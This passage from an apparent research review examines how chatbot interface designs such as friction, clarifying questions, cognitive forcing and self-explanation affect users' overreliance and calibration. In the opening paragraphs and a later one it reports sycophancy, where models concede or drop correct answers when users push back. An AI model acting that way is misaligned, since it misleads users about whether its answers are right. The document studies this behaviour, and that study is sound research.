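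The model's reaction also depends on how the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared 11 challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." More aggressive challenges made the model more likely to give in. If a user gets a new answer after an angry message, the change may therefore be due more to the message's tone than to a mistake in the first answer.

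A model's tone can mislead users as well. In Lee's tests, one model, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but dropped only 20% of its right answers. A concession was therefore a poor sign that the first answer had been wrong.

### Six ways to add friction

Experiments on models show what someone could learn from a second prompt. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) instead tested what people do when an interface makes them work harder. The study used six versions of a GPT-4o chatbot, each with a different friction. Twenty-four people each wrote a paragraph of 50 to 80 words with every version, another with an ordinary ChatGPT-style chatbot and another without AI. The topics included nuclear power and space exploration.

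| Version | Friction | Prompts per task | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | None | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| User Echo | The user drafts a response before the chatbot replies | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with questions | 3.4 | 4.3 |
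| Timer Lockout | The reply disappears after 15 seconds, until the user reveals it again | No increase | 3.2 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | No increase | 3.0 |
| Writing without AI | – | – | 4.7 |

All six frictions increased workload, measured by ratings of mental and physical demand, effort, frustration and performance. The task also took longer with them. People took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, 6.6 with the 20-word minimum and 6.1 with the chatbot that only asked questions. Writing with any of the frictions took longer on average than writing without AI.

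In return, people remembered more of what they had written. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, they tried to reproduce their paragraphs, and two researchers scored the attempts from 0 to 1. The average was 0.38 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 for those written with the question-only version. Every friction except User Echo improved recall significantly. But recall was highest, at 0.88, when people wrote without AI, which was also faster than writing with any of the frictions.

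Participants also had to pick out which of four sentences they had written. About 15 of the 24 succeeded with the ordinary chatbot, 23 with the question-only version and all 24 with the one-sentence version. Chen and Gero suggest that the last two versions worked because they left people to put the text together themselves. User Echo asked people for their ideas first but then gave them a fairly complete passage to adopt.

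People didn't always use the added steps as the designers intended. To reach the 20-word minimum, one participant added long strings of repeated letters to ordinary requests, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Another complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". These participants sent longer prompts without necessarily thinking more about the topic, so designers can't assume that requiring a minimum length or number of prompts will produce reflection.

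Even people who accepted the frictions often used their extra turns to produce text. When the chatbot replied in single sentences, one participant asked separately for a thesis statement, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. Prompting this way may give the writer more control over the paragraph, but the participant didn't use any of those prompts to ask whether a claim was true.

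Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal, the two versions that restricted access to the reply, mostly made people ask for shorter replies or write the text themselves. Coping with the "sudden loss of info" interrupted one participant's thinking. Chen and Gero had also considered making people wait longer for a reply but dropped the idea because it seemed excessive for a short exchange.

The study didn't measure calibrated trust. The writing topics required no factual research, and participants didn't estimate how accurate their paragraphs were or look for errors. Remembering a paragraph better might help someone notice a mistake later, but people can also remember false claims well. The evidence so far suggests that these frictions increase learning and a sense of authorship but take considerably more time.

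### Clarifying questions

A chatbot can also lengthen the exchange by asking the user clarifying questions before it answers. These can improve the answer by collecting information the chatbot needs. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the questions also change how carefully people read the answer.

The 180 participants each judged three plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat. Each plan was supposed to meet three stated requirements, but only one met them all, and the other two each broke one. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each plan.

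In the smart-lock scenario, for example, the lock had to be working within a week. The chatbot might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty plan matched the user's choice to install it themselves but included a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every error by comparing the plan with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

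| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in correct plans (of 100) | 70 | 78 |
| Confidence in faulty plans | 57 | 63 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions raised acceptance of correct plans by 15 percentage points and of faulty plans by 13. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so people accepted more plans without getting much better at telling good ones from bad ones. Confidence rose similarly, although the increase for faulty plans could have been due to chance.

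Ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a survey of trust alone would not have shown the change in behaviour. But people who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better and were more satisfied with it.

Participants who were asked questions accepted more faulty plans, mainly when the error concerned a topic that the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of those plans and 43% of plans with errors on other topics, compared with 39% in the group without questions. They named the error in a follow-up request 23% of the time when the chatbot had asked about the topic and 37% when it hadn't. People who had discussed how to install the lock may have felt that the installation was settled.

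The plan also followed the preferences people had just expressed, which may have made it more convincing. Zheng and colleagues can't separate this effect from the effect of being asked questions. Not all of the extra acceptance was a mistake. People made fewer requests based on personal preference after clarifying questions (11% of plans, compared with 19%), which suggests the questions made the plans suit them better.

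The added acceptance matters more when the chatbot is wrong more often. If 10 plans in 100 were faulty and people reacted as they did here, they would accept about four of the faulty plans when no questions were asked and about five when questions were asked. A plan that fits better could be worth that extra risk for many everyday purchases, but it might not be for a drug dose or a legal deadline.

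After the experiment, the researchers explained the errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them. Participants had accepted the faulty part of the plan in 92% of cases where they reported noticing nothing, 90% where they reported only suspecting a problem, and 24% where they reported noticing the specific error. The explanation may have influenced what participants remembered, but the results suggest that a vague doubt rarely leads people to act. A follow-up question might help if it prompted people to recheck a particular requirement, such as the delivery date.

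The errors in this experiment were also relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. The law student has a harder task, because there is no list on the screen showing the right county.

### Friendly conversation and a button for checking

Longer exchanges also give a chatbot more chances to sound personal and attentive. Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false information in *Chat but Verify*. McVerry (2026) describes the experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article for Penn State's news service. The 477 participants believed they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each sent one of the sample prompts and got a false answer, such as a claim that ginger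 can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

People who got a highly conversational reply found the false information more credible than those who got a less conversational one. Everyone sent only one prompt, so the difference came from the style of the reply, not the length of the conversation. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) similarly found that a warm style made people agree more with incorrect answers from chatbots used for information search.

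Liao and Sundar also varied whether people were warned about the answer and whether they could check it. Some saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to check the information before continuing, could choose whether to click it, or had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check, not among those who only saw the icon. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it.

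The button worked because it gave people evidence about the particular claim, which a general warning can't do. But people who chose to click may already have been more suspicious. And since every answer was false, lower trust was always the right reaction. To show that a verification button helps people calibrate their trust, an experiment would also need true answers, which people should trust as much or more after checking.

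Yazan and colleagues found that some people always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, even when the tools are available. An optional button therefore won't help people who never press it. Making the button compulsory would reach them, but they may click through it mechanically, like the participant who typed strings of letters to reach 20 words.

### Whether more turns inform or reassure

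Spending longer with a chatbot can make people feel they understand it better. In the user study reported in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people who used an ordinary chat window rated both their trust in the model and their ability to predict it more highly afterwards than before. Those who also saw a visualisation of the model's internal activity showed no such increase. The increase therefore seems to have depended on what people could see, and not just on how long they spent chatting.

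Text added to the conversation can also correct or mislead the model. Tran gave four models a sentence from a reference document after they had repeated a wrong answer. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while sentences without it corrected 2% to 12%. The law student could likewise paste in the passage of the court's opinion that names the county, but has to be sure of the source. When Tran simply stated a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 77 of the 119 answers it had got right.

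Additional turns mostly reassure users unless they add evidence that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Asking the same model again often adds little of this evidence, and clarifying questions made people accept both good and bad plans. Challenging an answer can be informative if the model can work through the problem again. Opening a source can be more informative because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

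The Aalto proposal still needs a direct test. Researchers could randomly assign people to send one prompt or several on questions with known answers, and specify whether the extra prompts must ask the chatbot to repeat its answer, work through the solution or give a source. They would need to compare people's AUCs as well as their average confidence.

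## Experiments that make users answer or explain before accepting

Designers can also have users answer the question first or explain why an answer is right, instead of adding more text from the chatbot. The theories described earlier suggest this will help most when users already know something relevant.

The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Clinicians have tried cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which interrupt a doctor at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought these methods into research on AI advice.

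### Holding back the AI's advice

Participants looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, picking each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI, not a chatbot, gave them suggestions. The researchers wrote these in advance so that 75% identified the right ingredient to replace and the rest identified one that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

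Three designs held back the AI's advice:

- Answering first: people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- Waiting: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- Asking: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Two simple designs showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation that gave the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. One also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. In a sixth version, people worked without AI. The analysis included 199 people in the United States.

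| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked it when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people using them still did far worse than people without AI on questions where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy over all questions hardly changed, because they picked the right ingredient about 5 percentage points less often when the AI was right. That figure is calculated from the table's first two rows, given that three in four suggestions were right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing less reliance on both correct and incorrect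 advice.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) goes further, listing cognitive forcing among the methods that reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. That seems too harsh for this experiment. People given plain explanations followed right suggestions about 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with cognitive forcing the gap was about 19 points. Like the student in the first section, people in the forcing group got better at telling right answers from wrong ones but lost most of the benefit by rejecting more right answers.

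If people reacted the same way to a better AI, forcing would lower their accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, it would lower their accuracy by between 2 and 3 percentage points. These figures are rough because they depend on a small difference between rounded averages.

The benefit was also smaller on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, 9% of choices were fully correct with forcing and 3% with plain explanations. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this could have been due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

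### Who benefits and who objects

The experiment's average ratings only weakly support the trade-off it is well known for, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On five-point scales, people found the forcing designs more complex than the plain ones (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

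The evidence for the trade-off is mostly correlational. People who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation would appear even if every design were equally popular, because people who trust an AI more tend to follow its wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a higher and a lower half.

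| | Higher half, plain | Higher half, forcing | Lower half, plain | Lower half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Whole task right when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would use it often (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

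Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing helps people more if they enjoy thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between those who do and those who don't. The evidence for this difference is suggestive at best. Only the half of participants who most enjoyed thinking improved significantly on the whole task, but a significant result in one half and not the other doesn't show that the halves differ. On spotting the right ingredient, the two halves gained nearly the same amount, 21 and 17 percentage points.

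Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking trusted the system less and were less willing to use it when they were forced to think, while ratings from the half who enjoy thinking less didn't fall. Those who enjoy thinking may have preferred to decide for themselves when to think hard.

### Answering before asking ChatGPT

An experiment with a chatbot shows that answering first can also have the opposite effect and make people rely on AI more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people in the United Kingdom two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One was the bat-and-ball problem. The other was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant has to decide whether to switch. (Switching wins two times in three.)

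One group worked without AI. A second could consult ChatGPT from the start by clicking any of three prepared prompts. The third could first answer alone or skip that step, and then saw the puzzle again with ChatGPT available.

| | People | Average score | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33% | – |
| ChatGPT from the start | 41 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Answer first: before ChatGPT | 39 | 38% | – |
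| Answer first: with ChatGPT | 39 | 67% | 1.33 |

ChatGPT's replies were always right, so consulting it could only help, but many people who had it from the start didn't use it. People who answered first used twice as many prompts and scored 18 percentage points higher. Their first answers were little better than those of the group without AI, which suggests that they gained from consulting ChatGPT rather than from thinking harder about the puzzle.

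Answering first therefore reduced underreliance in this experiment. Committing to an answer may have made people curious to check it, although seeing the same puzzle twice may also have made them suspect their first answer was wrong. The experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong reply from ChatGPT. If it had been wrong, consulting it twice as often could have lowered their scores.

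Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This may be because people who stop to think can check an AI's list of a meal's ingredients against the photo, but have no similarly easy way to check a forecast of violence.

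### Questioning the AI's plan

AI tools for longer jobs often show the user a plan of the steps they will follow. A mistake in the plan can spoil every later step, and people may accept a plausible plan as readily as a plausible answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help people review such plans.

The 214 participants each reviewed AI work on five writing tasks. In one task, the AI analysed 971 words of reviews of a productivity app, and participants saw its six-step plan and 521-word draft. The researchers had planted errors in three of the five plans. One had a wrong step, one had a missing step and one had irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through the forcing function for their group, then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

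| Group | People | What they had to do before the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions questions, then the what-if questions |

The researchers counted it as overreliance when participants, in their feedback, accepted work that contained a planted error. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only these two groups differed reliably. The abstract says that the assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but overreliance wasn't significantly lower with them than with no questions. The groups also didn't differ reliably in underreliance, which was measured on the two tasks without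 errors.

The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures but the least accurate in a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group without questions. The paper describes the two results as consistent, although as printed they contradict each other.

Tasks with planted errors also had lower accuracy than the others in the raw figures but higher accuracy in the adjusted ones. A simple explanation would be that inaccurate feedback was coded as accurate in the adjusted analysis. If so, the assumptions questions would have more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback compared with no questions. Until someone settles this, the study is weak evidence for either conclusion.

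Uneven dropout is another reason to doubt the result. The researchers assigned participants in rotation, so the groups began at about the same size. Judging by the final sizes, about 15 more people must have left the assumptions group before finishing than left the group without questions. Those who stayed in the assumptions group may have been more careful to begin with.

Ghosh and colleagues treat a changed readiness rating as a sign that people have reconsidered how far to trust the work. The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the groups with no questions or what-if questions, but the difference was no longer significant after the adjustment. Changes in either direction counted, so a person who became more confident in faulty work would have been counted as reconsidering, as would one who became more suspicious.

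Average workload didn't differ reliably between the groups, but participants rated the assumptions questions themselves as less demanding than the combined set. They rated the combined set as the most helpful, although it didn't measurably reduce overreliance. How helpful they found the questions was therefore a poor guide to whether they caught more errors.

Interviews with another 12 people suggest how a question about assumptions could work. One of them had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The question made them go back to a particular step, where they saw that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the material. This gave them something specific to check. Imagining that a step has failed doesn't, because any plan would suffer if an important step failed, whether or not the step was a good idea.

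### Explaining what the chatbot said

In Aalto University's news article about the logic studies, Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that an AI could ask users whether they can explain their reasoning further. She expects this to make them engage more, think critically and "face their illusion of knowledge". Her suggestion fits research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. None of the experiments above tested her suggestion, and the nearest tests come from education.

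In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) built a chatbot called Deep3 with three ways of making students think. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to use one of these or an ordinary chatbot. Each person spent a few minutes learning about an academic concept and also solved a puzzle about coins and a balance scale, in random order.

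In one version, called "future-self explanations", the chatbot answers a question and then asks the student to explain what they understood. It evaluates the student's explanation, corrects any misunderstanding and may ask for another attempt. Students wrote about one explanation per task on average.

After each task, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answers.

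| Concept task | Ordinary chatbot | Students explain in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | 4.65 | 4.32 |
| Graded understanding (0 to 3) | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| Self-rating as a share of its range | 91% | 83% |
| Grade as a share of its range | 63% | 79% |
| Gap | 28 points | 4 points |

People who explained judged their understanding much more accurately, at least on average. About two-thirds of the improvement came from their higher grades and a third from their lower self-ratings.

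But the closer match only describes the averages. Eleftheriou and colleagues don't test whether the gap between self-rated and graded understanding differed across the groups, and a rating of 4 out of 5 for understanding isn't a prediction of a particular grade. The difference in grades was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073). The paper reports nearly the same statistical test results for self-ratings and grades, so it is unclear whether the self-ratings differed reliably either.

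Even if the gap did shrink, that would show only a fall in bias. Each person gave one rating per task, so the study can't show whether they knew which parts of their answer were right.

The ordinary chatbot also gave a single long answer, while the other versions usually kept to a paragraph or two and offered buttons for summaries and quizzes. Students may therefore have learned more because they had less to read or could test themselves. Deep3's third version, guided hints, withheld the solution and led students through the problem one step at a time. It produced the largest gain in the study, raising scores on the coin puzzle by 1.14 standard deviations over the ordinary chatbot.

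One student who had to explain a concept described scrolling back up to make sure they had understood the chatbot's answer. This is a sensible way to learn from a reliable text, but it doesn't check whether the answer is true, which would require another source.

### Explaining one's own solution

Students can also explain why their own answer is right. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), 92 people practised calculus for an hour. After solving each problem, one group went straight to the next problem, one picked the right explanation from three options, and one wrote an explanation in their own words. A language model marked the written explanations and commented on them.

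For example, the program asked why a function can be continuous at a point but not differentiable there, meaning that its graph is unbroken but has no single slope at that point. When a student answered "Because it is what it is", the program replied that the answer contained no mathematical reasoning. When a second attempt mentioned a sharp corner, the program asked the student to add that the slopes on the two sides don't match. After two unsuccessful attempts, it showed a model explanation.

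| | No explanation | Choosing an explanation | Writing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems completed in the hour | 58.9 | 43.8 | 16.9 |
| Score before | 75.2% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Score after | 84.6% | 81.3% | 85.2% |

Students who wrote explanations did as well on ordinary problems as those who did plain practice, after working through fewer than a third as many practice problems. Students also got a new kind of problem, which asked whether a function was differentiable at a point when its slope on one side was unknown. The right answer was that there wasn't enough information. Those who had practised writing explanations gave better reasons, by 11.9 percentage points. They also chose the right answer more often, by 9.3 points, but that difference could have been due to chance.

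Recognising that there isn't enough information is close to what a chatbot user needs to do. The law student would benefit from noticing that nothing in front of them establishes the county. But the study provides only weak evidence that explaining teaches this. The clearest gain was in the quality of the reasons, and it was one significant result among several comparisons. A language model scored the final explanations, and a language model had also marked the practice ones. Students may therefore have partly learned to write explanations that such a model scores highly, although its scores agreed fairly well with human graders' scores.

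Earlier research gives similarly mixed support. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by McEldoon and others as showing that explaining led to better conceptual understanding than extra practice, but Chen and colleagues cite it as showing that the advantage disappeared when the comparison group spent the time on more problems.

### Explanations that end in a question

The chatbot can also turn its explanation into a question, asking the user whether a claim follows from the evidence instead of saying why it does or doesn't. *Don't just tell me, ask me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this idea. According to Eleftheriou and colleagues' summary, people were better at spotting flaws in reasoning when the AI framed its explanations as questions than when it simply stated its reasons.

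This is closer to judging answers than either learning study was, because people had to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also distinguish questions that prompt people to reason about an answer from the clarifying questions in their own experiment, which only collected preferences.

The content of the question probably matters a good deal. "Does the court's opinion say where the farm was?" would send the law student to the evidence, but they wouldn't know what to look for if asked only "Are you sure?" A chatbot can ask the more specific question only if it can estimate where its answer might be weak. A study of school chatbots, cited by Eleftheriou and colleagues, suggests that questions may increase engagement without adding to learning.

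### Learning more and judging answers better

In Deep3 and the calculus course, students learned from an AI without having to decide whether to believe it. Neither study planted wrong AI answers and counted how many people accepted them, so neither can show a change in overreliance. Better grades are evidence that people understood the material, which is valuable in itself, but not that they would reject a false reply.

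Feedback from the same chatbot could make matters worse. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a student that a function is differentiable at a sharp corner, then asks for an explanation. It may praise a student who repeats the mistake and correct one who objects that the slopes don't match. If the chatbot marks each explanation against its own answer, a good mark shows only that the two agree, and the student becomes more confident whether the answer is right or wrong.

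The calculus course largely avoided this problem because its designers had prepared the exercises and the correct principle behind each one. An ordinary chatbot has no such answer key for users' questions. Explaining is therefore safer in a course, where someone has already checked the material, than in an open conversation.

What people learn can still improve their later judgement if it applies to the next answer. For example, someone who understands why a sharp corner has no single slope can catch a chatbot's mistake about another function, but knowing where one Arkansas farm was doesn't help them check the location of another. Skills and principles should carry over better than single facts, but to show this, a study would have to test people on new AI answers, some of them wrong.

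Asking users to answer or explain before they accept the AI's answer can improve their judgement more directly, because it can reveal where they disagree with the AI. Drafting a response before the chatbot replies doesn't guarantee this, because the chatbot may then supply a fairly complete passage for the user to adopt, as it did in the study of six frictions.

### Whether people would put up with it

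A feature that improves judgement is of little use if people switch to a chatbot without it. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that students who become more aware of their gaps will feel less capable and give up on Deep3, and they think many students who liked it would still stay with the chatbots they already use. But they didn't measure whether anyone stopped using it, and ratings of trust and user experience didn't differ reliably between the four versions.

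In the calculus study, 104 of the 196 people who passed the screening question dropped out of a session that took almost two hours. Dropout rates were similar in all three groups, so writing explanations doesn't seem to have driven away more people than ordinary practice. In the study of AI plans, more people left the assumptions group than the control group, but the group that had to answer both sets of questions lost hardly any more people than the control group. The number of questions alone therefore can't explain who left. Participants in both studies were paid, so they had more reason to stay than someone using a free chatbot at home.

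People can also keep using a tool without doing the extra work. Another version of Deep3 offered counterarguments and questions about plausible alternatives. Students saw about 2.5 of its quizzes per task and answered about 0.8. They reported little frustration, perhaps because they could skip the quizzes. Some students who had to explain the answer in their own words thought the request was just part of the chatbot's reply and weren't sure they had to respond.

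*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats the choice to rely on an AI as weighing effort against benefit, with forcing functions changing how much effort a decision takes. If that is right, designers could reduce overreliance more by making answers easier to check than by forcing people to think. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites an experiment in which people saw part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong answers, but less than showing the whole solution did.

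Another way to limit the annoyance, which Buçinca and colleagues suggest, is to interrupt people only when it is likely to improve their decision. The earlier set of 20 legal questions, in which the chatbot gets 14 right and marks 8 answers "low confidence" (4 right and 4 wrong), shows what this could achieve. Suppose forcing works as it did in the meal experiment, where it adds 0.19 of a right answer for each question the chatbot gets wrong and removes 0.05 for each one it gets right.

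| Where the chatbot makes the student stop and think | Gained on its wrong answers | Lost on its right answers | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 answers | 1.1 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| The 8 marked answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| The 12 unmarked answers | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Interrupting the student only on the marked answers gives a slightly better result with less than half the interruptions. If each interruption were a 30-second wait, the student would wait 4 minutes in total instead of 10. The gain is small in either case because the interruptions leave most of the errors in place. Interrupting only on marked answers also depends on the chatbot's confidence being low when it is wrong, so a confident error such as the Polk County reply could pass without an interruption.

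## Experiments with reflection prompts and feedback on self-assessment

A reflection prompt gives the law student no new information about *Loveless v. Diehl*, whereas outcome feedback tells the student whether the chatbot's answer was right. A student who learns that the farm was in Faulkner County knows that the chatbot made a mistake and that their own confidence in its answer was misplaced.

Some tools instead show people how they have been using a chatbot, for instance how often they ask it for complete answers. Users may learn something new about their behaviour this way, but they still have to work out for themselves which answers are right.

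### Feedback on how people use an assistant

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people in the United Kingdom practise fraction arithmetic. Participants worked through ten practice problems and then took a six-problem test without help. After each practice problem, everyone saw the correct solution. The researchers divided participants at random into five groups:

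- No AI: people practised alone.
- AI only: people could ask an AI assistant for help while practising. It gave hints by default and the complete answer only on request.
- Feedback: people had the assistant and, after each practice problem, saw a short summary of how they had used it.
- Reward: people had the assistant, but their points for a right answer depended on how much help they had asked for. They earned 10 points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.
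- Both: people had the assistant, the feedback and the reward.

A language model wrote the feedback under three headings: "How you used the assistant", "What that meant for your practice" and "Something to notice". People who had asked for a complete solution might read that their only practice on that problem was reading the working. The last part might include a question about whether they could have named the first step themselves. Below the text, a bar showed how the person and the assistant had divided the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

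The researchers instructed the model never to recommend a way of working, give praise or blame, or comment on whether an answer was right, because they wanted to find out what people would choose to do once they could see their own habits. People may still have been able to guess from the bar what the researchers hoped for.

| | No AI | AI only | Feedback | Reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
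| People | 146 | 137 | 144 | 138 | 139 |
| Used the assistant at least once | – | 69% | 67% | 61% | 53% |
| Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | – | 18% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Practice problems solved | 68% | 77% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Test problems solved | 65% | 62% | 67% | 58% | 64% |

Feedback cut requests for complete answers by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 30%, mainly by reducing repeated requests. After asking for one complete answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The group with feedback alone also asked for some kind of help on 13% fewer problems than the AI-only group, but this difference could have been due to chance.

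The reward reduced overall use of the assistant but didn't reliably reduce requests for complete answers or raise test scores. One participant asked for a push in the right direction "so i easily earn 5 points".

People who received feedback solved about 5 percentage points more of the test, or a third of a problem. This evidence is weak, because the result is statistically significant only under the test Maier and colleagues had planned, which looked for an improvement rather than a change in either direction. The usual 95% range for the effect runs from just below zero to 11 points. People with feedback also did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so at best the feedback made up for a small loss from practising with AI.

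Buçinca and colleagues worried that cognitive forcing would mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. Maier and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with their feedback and found no sign of one.

### No change in self-assessment

The study also measured how accurately participants judged their own performance. After the practice problems, they predicted how many of the six test problems they would solve without help. During the test, they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

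| | No AI | AI only | Feedback | Reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual test score (of 6) | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Predicted score (calculated) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Bias | −0.93 | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.68 | −0.55 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Neither bias (F(4,699) = 1.44, p = .219) nor AUC (F(4,396) = 0.60, p = .662) differed reliably between the groups. If the groups' conditions had no effect on bias, differences in it at least this large would appear about 22% of the time.

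The study was large enough to have detected a substantial benefit. Among people who had the assistant, those with feedback had an average bias of −0.58 and an AUC of 0.74, and those without it had −0.61 and 0.73. Judging by how much individuals varied, the true effect of feedback is probably smaller than a third of a problem on bias and smaller than 0.07 on AUC. (The AUC results are cruder, because each person gave only six answers. They also leave out 303 people who got every answer right or every answer wrong.)

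This is to be expected, because the feedback contained nothing about correctness. It showed people how much of the work they had handed over, and they then did more of it themselves. The correct solutions shown after each practice problem could have improved people's judgement, but every group saw them, so the experiment can't show whether they did.

The assistant also had the verified solution to every problem, so people had no wrong AI answers to catch. They rated their confidence in their own unaided answers, and the study doesn't show whether feedback would reduce overreliance on a chatbot that makes mistakes.

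### Why people expected to do worse than they did

Participants in the logic studies overestimated their scores by more than three questions out of 20, whereas every group in the fractions study underestimated theirs. Participants in the logic studies were judging work that most of them had done with ChatGPT, while those in the fractions study were predicting how they would do on a test they had not seen and would take alone.

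Maier and colleagues didn't test what made people pessimistic, but the order of the problems may have contributed. The practice problems got harder, and each of the last three took three steps of arithmetic. Only two of the six test problems were that long. People who based their prediction on the problems they had just done would have expected a harder test than they got.

Participants also found practice mentally demanding, with average effort ratings between 7.2 and 7.8 on a nine-point scale. The research on reasoning described earlier suggests that people feel less sure of answers that took effort. Because participants saw each solution, they couldn't overlook their mistakes.

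The assistant probably did not cause the underestimation, since people who practised without it underestimated themselves the most. People also did not mistake its help for their own ability. The AI-only group solved 77% of the practice problems, equivalent to 4.6 out of 6 on the test, but predicted a score of only 3.2.

People who underestimate their own abilities can also make poor choices about when to use AI. People who began the study with less confidence in their fraction skills asked for complete answers more often, although some may have needed the help.

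### Cues during an AI search

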